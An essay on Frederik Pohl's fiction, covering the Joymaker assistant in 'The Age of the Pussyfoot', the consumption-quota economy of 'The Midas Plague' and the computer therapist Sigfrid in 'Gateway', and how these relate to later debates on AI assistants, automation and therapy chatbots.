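# Frederik Pohl's fiction in later debates about AI therapists, digital minds, personal assistants and automation

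## Pohl and the Joymaker, a pocket computer assistant imagined in 1965

Frederik Pohl (1919–2013) was an American science fiction writer and editor whose career ran for more than seven decades. He made his name in the 1950s with satires of advertising and consumer life, above all *The Space Merchants* (1953), a novel he wrote with Cyril Kornbluth about a world under the rule of private corporations and their advertisers. From late 1961 to mid-1969 he edited the magazines *Galaxy* and *If*. The Pohl scholar Michael Page, in Middletown Public Library's *Interview with Michael Page* (2020), thought him in many ways as important an editor as John W. Campbell, the most famous in the field. Four of Pohl's inventions resemble later technologies or worries:

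- "The Midas Plague" (1954) is a story about an economy in which robots make so much that people have a duty to use it all up.
- *The Age of the Pussyfoot* (a serial in 1965–66, a book in 1969) gives nearly everyone a portable computer assistant, the Joymaker.
- *Gateway* (1977) has a rich and guilty man talk to Sigfrid von Shrink, a computer program that gives psychotherapy.
- The sequels to *Gateway*, which began to appear in 1980, keep the minds of dead people running in machines.

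*Gateway* won science fiction's main prizes, and the SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik* entry calls it almost certainly his best novel. *The Age of the Pussyfoot* has a smaller reputation. Pohl ran it in *Galaxy* while he was the magazine's editor, and people remember it today mostly for the Joymaker.

### Pohl's own view of prediction

In *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, a lecture from the 1970s, Pohl gave little weight to the genre's correct predictions. Writers had described tens of thousands of machines, he pointed out, and it would be remarkable if none had come true. He also argued that if a forecast helps you change the future, then the future is not fixed and the forecast can fail. A fortune teller who tells you that a truck will certainly kill you outside her door has not helped you. Her warning is useful only if you can avoid the truck, and in that case her prediction is unreliable.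 On this view, science fiction offers something like a mail-order catalogue of possible futures, from which readers can pick the ones they want and work towards them.

Pohl applied the argument to his own work. The central warning of *The Space Merchants*, that advertising would take over private and public life, had not come true by the time of the lecture, but some of the background had. People in Tokyo and Los Angeles were wearing filters against polluted air, as they do in the book. *Gladiator-at-Law* (1955), another novel he wrote with Kornbluth, has a similar mix of hits and misses. According to the profile in MIT's *Frederik Pohl* (1997), the two men foresaw that producers would simulate costly shows on a computer first, but had them feed the computer with punch cards.

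Pohl could also be flippant about prediction. In a 1987 letter for a time capsule, reprinted in Gizmodo's *RIP Sci-Fi Author Frederik Pohl* (2013), he compared his method to "cold reading", the trick fake psychics use to seem to know a stranger's life. He told the readers of 2012 that they lived in peace and near-Utopia. He explained that nuclear war was more likely, but that if it happened nobody would be around to prove him wrong. Such scepticism remains common among people who write about the genre. Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* (2026) calls science fiction's record of accurate prediction "abysmal".

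The remark on prediction most often credited to Pohl is that a good story should foresee "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Lex Books' *A good science fiction story should be able to predict* prints it under his name without a source, so it is safest to treat the attribution as unconfirmed. O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, traced the idea to a 1953 essay by Isaac Asimov, a close friend of Pohl's, who wrote that in 1880 the car was easy to predict and the traffic problem very hard. Robert Heinlein made a related point about cars and courtship in 1966, as did the editor Gardner Dozois about drive-in cinemas in 1972. Pohl does not appear in O'Toole's account.

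Pohl did, however, express the thought himself in the 1970s lecture. He imagined a science fiction writer and an analyst from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did a lot of forecasting for the US government, listening to the Sermon on the Mount. With luck, the analyst might foresee St Peter's basilica and perhaps the crusades. Only the writer would foresee the Spanish Inquisition, or Thursday night bingo at the local church. By that standard, the Joymaker is interesting for its effects on the people who carry it.

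### Citation, collaboration and resemblance

A story can resemble a later machine without having influenced it. Pohl recognized this problem, and in *The Study of Science Fiction*, an essay he wrote about 1996, he asked historians of science to find out how stories had influenced actual research. His examples vary a good deal in strength. The physicist Leo Szilard credited a novel by H. G. Wells with part of the inspiration for his work on nuclear energy. This is a documented citation, in which a later writer names the earlier author or work. Pohl also remembered news reports of a group marriage in Scandinavia that exactly matched one in a Heinlein novel, although the reports did not mention Heinlein. This is a resemblance, a likeness that a reader notices but whose origin nobody has shown. In a collaboration, the novelist works directly with the scientist, as Pohl did with the roboticist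 Hans Moravec on an article about minds in machines.

A citation often shows only that someone had read the book, or remembered it once the technology had arrived, so it does not prove influence. An admission of borrowing is better evidence, and the novelist John C. Wright made one about *The Age of the Pussyfoot*. In *Frederik Pohl Rest in Peace*, Wright (2013) said that any parallels between that book and his own *Count to a Trillion* were his borrowings from Pohl. The novel therefore did influence later fiction, but no phone maker or AI company seems to have said anything comparable about the Joymaker.

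### What the Joymaker does

Charles Forrester, the hero, dies in a fire in 1969 and is frozen until doctors revive him in 2527. In a passage addressed to newly revived people, Pohl likens the joymaker to a combination of telephone, credit card, alarm clock, portable bar, reference library and "full-time secretary". It looks something like a small sceptre. Forrester talks to it, and it answers aloud, always calling him "Man Forrester". It holds his messages until he asks for them, orders food and goods, and can find other people who allow it to. It also senses his heartbeat and breathing, and a central computer can respond by ordering it to release a drug from its own reservoirs or by sending help.

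The device does almost no computing itself. The link post *Joymaker by Frederik Pohl from The Age of The Pussyfoot* quotes the novel's explanation that the Joymaker is a transponder, a small radio set that connects its owner to the city's central computing facilities "on a shared-time, self-programming basis". Time-sharing was new in the 1960s. A computer then cost far too much for one person, so engineers had it switch rapidly among many users. Each user sat at a terminal, often connected by telephone line, and seemed to have the whole machine to themselves. Pohl had seen an early system of this kind. He replaced the telephone line with radio and the keyboard with speech, and gave everyone a handheld terminal.

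Computer scientists had similar ideas. John McCarthy, one of the originators of time-sharing, described a terminal in every home, connected by telephone to a shared computer that held books, catalogues and airline schedules. He began *The Home Information Terminal* (McCarthy, 1971) by remarking that visionaries had often proposed this. Pohl took a proposal that experts were already discussing and asked what it would be like to live with.

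Forrester finds the Joymaker expensive and confusing. After a party, it tells him that a woman he doesn't remember has left a message and that a man from Mars has taken out a hunting licence on him. He doesn't understand much of either message. The woman, Adne Bensen, is someone he met at the party, and she wonders why he has been ignoring her. The licence allows the man to kill Forrester as long as he pays for Forrester's revival, and the man and his friends soon beat Forrester badly enough to put him in hospital. Forrester later loses a well-paid job because he responds too late to a request from his employer.

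Forrester starts with a quarter of a million dollars and thinks he is rich. Because the central computer pays for everything automatically, he does not notice what his orders cost, and the twentieth-century food he likes is a luxury in 2527. Adne has to tell him that he will soon be broke. He takes a job watching over machinery, learns that radiation killed everyone who held it before him, and walks out mid-shift despite the Joymaker's warnings. He loses the rest of his money to fines, and loses the Joymaker too.

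Life without a Joymaker is not miserable, since rich visitors hand out cash and the cheap restaurants have coin-operated Joymakers on the tables. But some of those visitors come to kill someone whose revival they will not have to pay for. Pohl came closer to predicting the device's consequences, such as people spending money without noticing and getting into trouble over an unread message, than its functions.

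### Its readers

The warmest praise comes from other novelists. In 2011 Tor Books, which was about to publish a new novel by Pohl, asked writers for their favourites among his books. David Brin called *The Age of the Pussyfoot* "just about the only work of prophetic fiction" to foresee citizens carrying portable, computerised assistants, and compared the Joymaker to Jules Verne's submarines. Neil Gaiman and Larry Niven both picked the novel. Niven liked how many trends Pohl had predicted at once, and the device, which he misremembered as a "joystick", made him think of the iPad. Gaiman wrote that the Joymaker "sits in the back of my head" as phones turn into music players, secretaries, friends and credit cards.

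These citations are documented, but they come from sources friendly to Pohl. The publisher had a book to sell, and Pohl had been the first to publish most of Niven's early work, as Page's interview records. All three also wrote after the iPhone came out, when the joymaker's resemblance to a smartphone was easier to notice.

Brin's claim that the book was nearly alone is somewhat overstated. Murray Leinster's story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) has networked home computers, and the University of Kentucky lecture notes *A Logic Named Joe* list databases, video, weather reports, stock prices and telephone calls among their features. Leinster's machines sit on desks, though. Niven himself, with Jerry Pournelle, put pocket computers in *The Mote in God's Eye*, but not until 1974. Pohl still has a good claim to an early and unusually full picture of an assistant that ordinary people carry, talk to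 and pay for.

Critics have been less impressed by the novel than by the Joymaker. The SF Encyclopedia entry places the book among early solo novels that "lack the vitality of his collaborations with Kornbluth", but credits it with an interesting prediction of the multi-function mobile phone linked to a computer. Nicholas Whyte took a similar view in *The Age of the Pussyfoot, by Frederik Pohl* (2026), on his blog From the Heart of Europe, writing that parts of the story have aged badly but that the Joymaker is impressive for 1965. Whyte also considered Pohl's timing. In a 1968 afterword, Pohl apologised for setting the story so far ahead and guessed that the real wait would be "Perhaps not even five decades." Apple launched the iPhone 39 years later, while Pohl was still alive. His guess holds for most of the Joymaker's functions, but less clearly for its role as a full-time secretary. The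 first iPhone did not take spoken requests, and assistants that can deal with almost any request arrived only in the 2020s, a few years outside Pohl's limit.

Pohl was among the writers who best foresaw the phone, but not among those who best foresaw present-day AI. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) scored works of fiction on how their AI comes into being, what it can do and how people use it. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) came first because its characters spend years teaching, maintaining and trying to sell their digital creatures. For consumer assistants, Yu ranked two works joint first: *Her*, the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, and "The Perfect Match", Ken Liu's 2012 story about a company's assistant that steers its user's shopping and dates. Pohl is neither in Yu's top five nor among the standouts, but he was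 the first to publish the work in fourth place, Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which a computer learns humour from people who grade its jokes. It began as a serial in *If* in the same winter that the Joymaker was running in *Galaxy*.

### Set against a phone of 2026

Yu's categories help explain the result. Pohl's portrayal of the Joymaker is strong on how people would use and pay for an assistant, but much weaker on where its abilities come from.

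| | Joymaker | Phone with an AI assistant, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Spoken, with a spoken answer | Spoken or typed |
| Computing | In the city's central computers | In data centres for the largest AI models, and partly on the phone |
| Payment | Automatic, through the central computer | Automatic or by a tap |
| Location | The computer tracks every device; the owner decides who may know | Much the same |
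| Health | Senses heartbeat and breathing, gives drugs, sends for help | A linked watch senses heartbeat and can call for help; no drugs |
| Source of its abilities | Programs in the central computers | Training on text and on human feedback |
| Long tasks alone | Not among its functions | Agents plan and carry out many steps |

The way phones compute is closer to Pohl's design now than it was in 2007. Early smartphones ran their programs on the phone itself, unlike Pohl's joymaker. The strongest AI assistants have returned to his design, in which the device sends a request to a distant computer that serves many people at once and passes on the reply.

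The biggest difference between the Joymaker and today's assistants is how the machine comes to understand a request. Today's assistants rest on language models, AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Further training, partly on people's judgments of the model's answers, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions without anyone writing rules for each task. Pohl's phrase "self-programming" may suggest that the city's computers worked out for themselves how to meet a request, but he described nothing like learning from text. He came nearest with Adne's job. She tries out new products and reports her reactions through her Joymaker, and the central computer combines them with information about her psychology to forecast sales. Many online businesses now depend on this kind of prediction from personal data.

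The Joymaker also has a narrower range than today's AI. Toohey (2026), in *The sci-fi machines that talk, but only about one thing*, observed that voice AI can now talk about anything, and asked whether anybody wants therapy from a fridge. The Joymaker handles far more than the single-topic machines Toohey had in mind, such as a cash dispenser that discourages long conversations, but the functions Pohl lists are all services, and Gaiman's "friends" are not among them. It can call a doctor or warn Forrester not to leave his shift, but it doesn't work through a long project on its own, as AI agents do. Yu mentions some agents that find new mathematical results.

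In the novel, whoever runs the central computers has power over everyone with a Joymaker. Late in the story, a club of machine-breakers gets control of the computers with help from hostile aliens. Forrester finds out and tries to reach the few medical technicians who are still awake, but the conspirators have programmed every terminal against him. He gets around this by walking up to an automated medic and cutting his own throat, because the medic's programming to save lives is the one instruction they have not managed to override. Brin, Gaiman, Niven, Whyte and the SF Encyclopedia's critics all write about what the device can do, but none discusses users' dependence on whoever runs it. The same concern applies fairly directly to an assistant that runs in a company's data centre, where the company can change how it behaves, raise the price or close an account.

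## An economy that forces people to consume: "The Midas Plague" and automation

Eleven years before the Joymaker, Pohl wrote about another society that a central computer helps run. In "The Midas Plague", which *Galaxy* published in April 1954, robots make so many goods that people have a duty to use them up, and the poor must consume the most. Morey Fry, who is poor, owns a twenty-six-room house, five cars and nine robots, while his wife, Cherry, the daughter of a rich judge, grew up in a five-room cottage. A few months into the marriage, she bursts into tears and tells Morey she is tired of being poor.

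### How the economy works

In the story, which Pohl reprinted in *The Best of Frederik Pohl* (1975), nuclear power and tireless robots allow factories to turn out far more than people want, so a National Ration Board gives every household a quota of goods to use up, counted in points. The lowest classes get the largest quotas. Each month people hand in ration books stamped to show what they have consumed. They also send back their worn-out possessions for inspection. When the Board decides that some of Morey's returns show too little wear, it adds 435 points to his quota for the month.

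Morey works only one day a week because, as Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018) explains, consuming his quota takes up the rest. When he is promoted to a higher class, he gets a smaller house, a lower quota and a second day of work. Cherry's father, who sits in court five days a week, calls work the greatest luxury in the world. He once worked six days a week, but his doctor made him cut down.

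Pohl applies the reversal to ordinary life. Drinkers in a bar argue over who may pay for the next round, since whoever pays gets the ration credit. Cherry's parents show their generosity at the wedding by agreeing to accept a car from the couple. Morey is the only patient in his group therapy, which has eleven therapists, and he hopes to afford a private analyst one day. At work he designs a gambling machine on which players stake their ration stamps. A jackpot excuses the winner from eating a freezerful of steaks, but on average the machine pays back only eight points for every ten.

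Morey's escape begins when he gets drunk with members of an anti-robot group. One of them tells him that too many robots make too much of everything, but people would starve without them. He goes home, orders his robots to consume for him, and forgets that he did. Weeks later he finds the butler robot wearing Morey's golfing shoes and hitting balls against a wall until the clubs bend.

By then Morey's record as a consumer has won him a promotion. He keeps the secret for a while, even when a journalist comes to write about him as a model consumer, and finally confesses to the Ration Board, which already knows. Every robot gets its instructions by radio from a computer called Master Control and sends information back, much as the Joymaker would later do. The officials adopt Morey's scheme for the whole country instead of punishing him.

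They are especially pleased with Morey's "satisfaction circuits", which make a robot want whatever is in surplus. In a demonstration, robots at a hat factory squabble over the hats they have made and then work harder to make more. Morey changes the setting, and they fight over gloves. Every family is to get a robot double of each member to do the consuming. Morey learns that Cherry is pregnant when he sees a very small robot among their doubles.

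### Horace Gold's premise and *Midas World*

The idea came from Horace Gold, then the editor of *Galaxy*. Pohl recalled in his afterword to the 1975 collection that Gold asked him for a story about a world whose problem was overproduction. Pohl refused, saying "I don't for one second believe any such world could exist." Gold kept asking for a year or so, and Pohl thought Gold must have tried all of the magazine's regular writers. LibraryThing's *The Midas Plague* also credits Gold, but relies on Pohl's account. Pohl eventually noticed that he had been working on the idea without meaning to. The story is a poor example of a prediction because Pohl thought its premise was impossible.

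Gold's premise had some precedents. SF Encyclopedia's *Economics* entry mentions Archibald Marshall's *Upsidonia* (1915), a satire about a world where the profit motive works in reverse. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the authorities favour sports that need elaborate equipment, to keep people buying things. Damon Knight's *Hell's Pavement* depicts a commercial dictatorship with consumption quotas, but it came out in 1955, a year after Pohl's story.

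Pohl returned to the setting in 1956 with "The Man Who Ate the World", about a man who cannot stop consuming after the need for it has gone. He wrote several more stories in the 1980s and collected them all in *Midas World* (1983). According to EBSCO's *Midas World by Frederik Pohl*, the abundance begins in the opening chapter, when an eccentric genius perfects the fusion reactor, hoping that an end to scarcity will bring peace, but corporations take control of it and encourage senseless consumption.

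The later stories focus more on what happens to the robots. In Ansible's review of *Midas World*, the critic David Langford traces this to the satisfaction circuits, because a robot that wants things is a little more like a person. By 1982 Pohl's robots have the vote, and one runs for Congress against a human who campaigns for robot rights. In "The Farmer on the Dole", a farm robot loses its job and goes to the city, where an employment office retrains it as a mugger. The office also gives it a literary critic's vocabulary to use up stock. By the last story humans are so rare that the robots in an apartment block panic when two humans move in. Langford liked much of this but thought the quieter new stories did not fit well with the farcical premise of 1954.

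### Why not make less?

The obvious objection is that the factories could stop. *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025), a blog essay on the story, describes how a market would handle unwanted goods. Prices would fall, some firms would go bankrupt, some plants would stand idle, and output would settle at about the amount people wanted.

An invented example shows what the quota adds. Suppose a household wants 20 shirts a year, robots can make shirts for $1 each, and the Ration Board sets a quota of 100. Suppose also that wearing out an unwanted shirt takes an hour of deliberate effort.

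| | Shirts made | Cost of making them | Hours spent on unwanted shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 20 | $20 | 0 |
| Quota | 100 | $100 | 80 |
| Quota, with robots wearing the extra shirts | 100 | $100 | 0 |

Morey's invention saves his household 80 hours, but the household still spends an extra $80 on shirts that benefit nobody. Making only 20 shirts would save both the time and the money. Pohl's officials reply that their system recovers the metals and loses only a little power and labour, both of which are plentiful, but this doesn't give anyone a reason for the waste.

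The fear behind "The Midas Plague" is of a general glut, in which an economy makes more of nearly everything than all its buyers together will buy. The standard reply, which goes back to the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say in the early nineteenth century, is that an economy can make too much of one thing but not of everything. On this argument, making goods creates incomes for workers and owners, and people want incomes in order to spend them. If shirts go unsold, people are spending the money on something else, so shirt prices fall and producers move into whatever people want more of.

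Stoddard sides with Say in *Economics in Science Fiction*, an essay for the Libertarian Futurist Society. Stoddard thinks Pohl, Huxley and Robert Heinlein all wrote under the influence of the Great Depression, when John Maynard Keynes had made the fear of overproduction respectable again. The fear was that unsold stock would cause losses, losses would cause layoffs, and people without wages would buy even less.

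Heinlein spelled out the reasoning in an early novel, *For Us, the Living*, with a card game that models an economy. In the game, wages come back to businesses as spending, but the owners' profits seem to disappear, so there is never enough money to buy everything. Stoddard replies that owners spend some of their profits on themselves and invest the rest, which pays for buildings, equipment, materials and labour.

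This is a good answer to Heinlein's game, in which profits always vanish. It is less effective against Keynes, who argued that people can want to save more than businesses want to invest, and that sales and jobs can then shrink for years before the gap closes.

Neither side of that dispute describes Morey's problem well. In a depression, people want goods they cannot pay for, and a government can help by giving them money. Morey's neighbours can have anything and are sick of it, so more money would be useless to them. Closing factories would also do them little harm, because the plant where Morey works has replaced even its robots with machines that guide themselves, and he regards his one day there as a treat. If people have had enough goods, they can take the benefit of automation as free time, as Pohl's rich already do.

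*Rent Seeking in SF* suggests why the factories might keep running. In economics, rent seeking means using political influence to secure an income without producing anything of extra value, for example through a protective tariff. The essay supposes that Pohl's producers, facing a glut, lobbied for a law that guarantees their sales, and it compares them with American farmers whom the government pays to destroy crops. This would explain a lot, but no manufacturer lobbies anyone in the 1954 story. The theory fits *Midas World* better, because corporations seize the fusion reactor there. In the original, Pohl only compares plenty to an addictive drug that society can't safely give up.

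The ending has a similar weakness. Langford found it implausible even on the story's own terms, and thought readers would ask "Why now and not before?" The country has had millions of robots for years, and nobody has thought of giving them the surplus. Pohl seems to have seen the difficulty, because one official admits that the answer "was there all the time for us to see". Morey even points out that simple wear-and-tear machines could destroy the goods as well as robots do, and he answers his own objection by making the robots enjoy it.

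### People as consuming machines

If the economics is this weak, the story's value may lie in its picture of people. Ryder (2020), in *Lessons from science fiction*, reads it as a satire on consumers who behave like robots. Morey eats, dresses and plays to somebody else's timetable, and his butler follows it just as well when Morey hands it over. Ryder thinks this shows how mechanical the human routine already was.

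Ryder connects the story with the "prosumer", a word the futurist Alvin Toffler introduced in 1980 for a consumer who also helps produce what they consume. Toffler was optimistic about prosumers. Pohl's version, from about 25 years earlier, is the robot in the hat factory that works harder so that it can own more hats. For Ryder, its modern equivalents are people who make social media content without pay, look at other people's, and supply data that helps advertisers sell them things. Ryder also discusses Uber passengers and drivers who rate each other.

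The comparison works well for the satisfaction circuits, because an outside party adjusts what the robots want and they experience the result as their own desire. It is less convincing on status. Ryder likens people who show off their purchases on Instagram to Pohl's consumers, who lose standing if they fail to consume. But in the story only the poor have to prove how much they use. Morey envies his boss for an office the size of a phone booth with nothing on the desk, and the journalist who interviews him compliments him on how little furniture he has.

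### Pohl in the automation debate

Pohl says in the 1975 afterword that teachers took the story more seriously than he had, and that it turned up in economics texts and sociology courses. He also remembers listening to the economist Robert Theobald lecture on a possible alternative future, and realising after twenty minutes that Theobald was telling the story of "The Midas Plague". Pohl's recollection is the only source for this, and he doesn't say whether Theobald named him. Theobald certainly worked on the subject. The Nation gave its whole issue of 11 May 1963 to his argument that abundance threatened the American economy, according to the magazine's *This Week in 'Nation' History*. He was also an early advocate of a guaranteed basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

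Another economist, Robert Heilbroner, came close to Pohl's premise in the same decade, when he reviewed a book on automation by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Heilbroner saw too much output as a threat to jobs rather than to leisure, as it is in Pohl's story. He doubted that demand could keep growing as fast as machines could raise output. If it could not, businesses would need fewer and fewer workers to make everything people were willing to buy.

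Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur who writes about automation, put the problem differently in 2013. Workers spend their wages, but the robots that replace them produce goods without buying any. In Pohl's ending, robots consume as eagerly as they produce, but this would not help the businesses Ford describes. The robot hat-makers in Morey's demonstration receive hats as a reward for working and have no money, so they can wear out a firm's stock but cannot pay for it.

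Few people now writing about AI and abundance name the story, and few of those who do are economists. Apart from the rent-seeking essay of November 2025, the recent citations are brief. SleuthSayers' *AI and the Purple Wage* (2026), a post on a crime writers' blog, mentions in passing that Pohl thought a life of robot-provided luxury could be too luxurious. Graham's *Work in the Future* (2026), an article in the journal *SFRA Review*, opens with a passage from *Midas World* in which every expert expects displaced workers to rise up and smash the machines, but nothing happens.

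Pohl explains the absence of riots by saying that the robots brought plenty. This explanation works in the story because nobody there depends on a wage, but it is much less reassuring for a country where most people pay for food and housing from their earnings.

### The worry in 2026

That difference mostly explains why Pohl's satire differs from the present argument, which is mainly about who will receive the income from automated production. One common measure is labour's share, the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the United States it has been declining since about 2000. The decline began long before today's AI systems, so they cannot have started it, but it is what one would expect from Ford's argument.

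Hardly anyone now worries that people will want too little. Pueyo's *AI*, an essay on how to avoid social collapse, assumes that in a world without scarcity people would want everything, including fifty beach houses each, so society would need some way to limit consumption. Pueyo proposes a basic income, which gives everyone money to spend but also caps the amount. Pohl's Ration Board instead sets a minimum that people must consume. Tom Wheeler's *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* is also about shortage. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, and Wheeler argues that falling prices will not be enough to give everyone fair access to AI.

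The closest parallel to Morey's butler also involves tokens. In 2026, some employees with targets for AI use have set AI systems to burn through tokens on work that nobody needs, so using up the tokens counts as an achievement, as using up golf balls did for Morey. This report notes the resemblance without claiming that Pohl's story influenced anyone.

Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* implies a darker reading of Pohl's happy ending. Drago compares a future economy run by AI with states that live on oil or other resources. Such states get their money without taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to look after them. AI that replaces labour could also weaken this incentive, because companies and governments would no longer need people's work. The Ration Board at least needs Morey to consume. Once the robots do that too, the economy no longer needs him, and his comfort depends on the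 goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

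## The computer therapist in Gateway and the debate over therapy chatbots

Pohl had made fun of therapy long before he wrote *Gateway*. In "The Midas Plague", Morey faces eleven therapists at once. Robinette Broadhead, the hero of *Gateway* (1977), has one, a computer program he calls Sigfrid von Shrink. Of Pohl's four inventions, Sigfrid has perhaps the most obvious counterpart today. In *Warning*, an article on chatbots and psychotherapy, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) cites a study that found "therapy and companionship" had become the most common reason for using AI. Yet people who write about therapy chatbots hardly ever mention Sigfrid.

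### How Sigfrid works

Gateway is an asteroid full of spaceships left behind by a vanished alien race, the Heechee. The ships still fly, but nobody understands the navigation settings, so prospectors go wherever the ship takes them. Some get rich, others come back with nothing, and many never return. Broadhead works in the shale mines that feed an overcrowded Earth until he wins a lottery and spends the money on a ticket to Gateway. Years later he is wealthy and lives in New York with the best medical cover available, but *Frederik Pohl's Masterpiece* (Brown, 2019) describes him as miserable.

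The novel alternates between Broadhead's time on Gateway and his sessions with Sigfrid. Gizmodo points out that he goes to therapy by choice and turns up reliably, but resents Sigfrid and seems determined to avoid whatever is making him unhappy.

In the first session, Sigfrid tells Broadhead to say anything that comes into his head. This is free association, a basic technique of psychoanalysis, the therapy Sigmund Freud founded. Broadhead says "Gateway", and Sigfrid remarks that he has made it sound like a question. Within about a page the machine calls him Bob, Rob and Robbie. Pohl prints part of Sigfrid's program beside the conversation, in numbered lines full of IF and GOTO commands.

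Noel Vera's obituary of Pohl on the blog Critic After Dark (2013) quotes at length from a later session that shows Sigfrid's method. Broadhead arrives with a dream full of sexual symbols and guilt, sure Sigfrid will love it. Sigfrid asks instead about Gelle-Klara Moynlin, the woman he loved on Gateway. When Broadhead objects, Sigfrid plays back a recording of him talking about pain and guilt he can't handle. Broadhead compliments Sigfrid on the recording and tries to return to his mother's part in the dream. Sigfrid says it knows he would rather talk about his mother, and asks him not to. Broadhead sometimes mentions painful things in the tone he would use to order coffee, but this doesn't seem to work either, because Sigfrid listens to his breathing and pauses as well as his words.

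Broadhead eventually gets a command that lets him override Sigfrid, the therapy program. Nicholas Whyte, in From the Heart of Europe's *Jeffty Is Five, Stardance, Gateway*, notes that the command changes their relationship very little. Whyte thinks the novel's pages of code prepare readers for this by reminding them that Sigfrid is a computer, so Broadhead is wrong to treat it as a person he can dominate.

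In the sessions, Broadhead finally talks about his last voyage, when he escaped from a black hole and left Klara and the rest of the crew behind. The mission made him rich. Time slows near a black hole, so from his point of view Klara is still falling in, and he can't mourn her as dead. After admitting all this, he asks whether Sigfrid calls this living. Sigfrid says yes, and adds, "in my best hypothetical sense, I envy it very much."

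### ELIZA and the machine therapists before Sigfrid

In 1966, eleven years before *Gateway*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. In its best-known role, it imitated a therapist trained in Carl Rogers's approach. Such therapists encouraged patients to lead the conversation and mostly reflected their statements back to them.

ELIZA looked for keywords and rearranged the user's sentence according to fixed rules. If someone typed that her mother ignored her, the program could pick out "mother" and ask to hear more about her family. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on." It understood nothing, and Weizenbaum chose the role of therapist partly because a therapist of this kind can hold a conversation while knowing very little.

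People confided in ELIZA all the same. Weizenbaum liked to tell how he asked his secretary to try the program, and after two or three exchanges she asked him to leave the room. 99% Invisible broadcast the story in his own words. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, some practising psychotherapists believed that ELIZA could automate talk therapy. Weizenbaum was dismayed, and he attacked this enthusiasm in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), published a year before *Gateway*. Pohl could easily have known about ELIZA, but nobody seems to have shown that he did.

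Fiction also had machine therapists before Sigfrid:

- In Margaret St. Clair's "Short in the Chest" (1954), the therapist is a robot with troubles of its own.
- In Robert Sheckley's "Bad Medicine" (1956), a man gets treatment from a mechanical therapist set up for Martians.
- In Philip K. Dick's *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch* (1965), Dr. Smile is a psychiatrist in a suitcase, whose job is to make his patient disturbed enough to avoid being drafted as a space colonist.

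Pohl therefore didn't invent the computer therapist. But the earlier examples are jokes about therapy that goes wrong because the machine has broken down, has the wrong patient or is trying to make him worse. Sigfrid is funny too, but it is good at its job. Unlike ELIZA, which followed the user's lead, Sigfrid remembers what Broadhead said months earlier and keeps bringing him back to it.

### Does the treatment work?

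Critics disagree about how seriously to take the sessions. They certainly contain satire. Broadhead keeps calling the machine stupid while it gets the better of him, and Vera reads their conversations as a game of cat and mouse. Brown sees another joke in the choice of a machine, since human psychologists can seem robotic to their patients when they hide their feelings and repeat the same phrases. But Brown also thinks the sessions feel very real, and that any humour in them is dark, because getting at the memories is so hard on Broadhead.

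Whyte is sure that Pohl drew on real experience of therapy, but his reason is that the sessions are not very interesting on their own. The claim is plausible, since Pohl wrote frankly about his mental health problems in his memoir, *The Way the Future Was*.

Other readers see the therapy mainly as a way of telling the story. Apocalypse Later suggests that Pohl makes Broadhead a mystery to match the Heechee. The sessions reveal at once that he survived and got rich, so the suspense is about what he did. Kirkus Reviews (1977) called the alien ships "mere background" to the story of analyst and patient. Bisson, introducing a German edition of the series, likewise calls Broadhead's journey "as much inward as outward".

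The therapy sessions don't work for every reader. Whyte, who admires the novel, compares reading them to hearing about someone else's dream. On the site Worlds Without End, the reader FatPresident (2016) complained that the psychotherapy in *Gateway* was already out of date when the book appeared, and that Sigfrid's treatment of Broadhead becomes "increasingly sadistic".

In *Absentee aliens* (Reactor, 2011), Jo Walton makes the best case that the treatment cures Broadhead. She compares the plot to *The Eumenides*, the play by Aeschylus in which a guilty man goes through an ordeal and comes out free of his guilt. She could think of no other example in science fiction. On this reading, Broadhead's pain is necessary because he has something awful to face.

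Pohl's own evidence supports her. Galaxy (1977) printed a postscript in August in which he explained that Sigfrid had seemed "more and more important" as he wrote, until he thought the novel might even be Sigfrid's story. He published it with a very short last chapter that he had cut from the book. In that chapter, Broadhead feels whole again and says of Sigfrid, "He healed me". He hopes to start healing Sigfrid in return. Without the chapter, the novel ends before anyone can tell whether the cure will last.

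### Who has cited Sigfrid

In July 2023 the reviewer James Davis Nicoll picked five works of science fiction and fantasy featuring therapists for *The Doctor Is In*, an article on Tor.com, and left out *Gateway*. The first commenter called it "The most obvious example". Another reader agreed, and a later one just wrote the title in capital letters. Commenters also brought up Dr. Smile, St. Clair's robot and Sheckley's machine. None of them compared any of these fictional therapists with ChatGPT, which had been available for nearly eight months.

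Whyte connects Sigfrid with a real chatbot, though only in passing. In a review first written in 2004, he remarked that computer therapy "doesn't seem so absurd at first glance", and mentioned a character in David Lodge's novel *Small World* whose deep conversations with ELIZA, or something like it, end badly. Whyte was writing as a science fiction reader, many years before language models.

Frances would be a likely person to cite Pohl. His warning about therapy chatbots appeared in August 2025, and in October he and Noorily, who writes about AI and the humanities, published *Chatbots in Myth, Folktales, & Art* (2025) in Psychiatric Times. The article covers works from the *Epic of Gilgamesh* to the films *Her* and *I Am Your Man*, and includes the golem, Frankenstein's creature, Isaac Asimov's robots and HAL 9000. It sorts its examples by why people make artificial beings, such as for love,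 free labour, war or immortality, but therapy isn't among the reasons. It leaves out Pohl and every other author of a machine therapist, a type of character of which Sigfrid is only the best known example. The omission is a little surprising in an article for psychiatrists.

Sigfrid is famous among science fiction readers but rarely mentioned in the professional debate over therapy chatbots. There is even less evidence that the character influenced anyone who builds them.

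### What the trials have found

Researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of therapy chatbots, and many found some benefit. But most of the chatbots studied follow a script, as APsA's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* points out. The scripts usually come from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Evidence about chatbots that compose their own replies is much newer.

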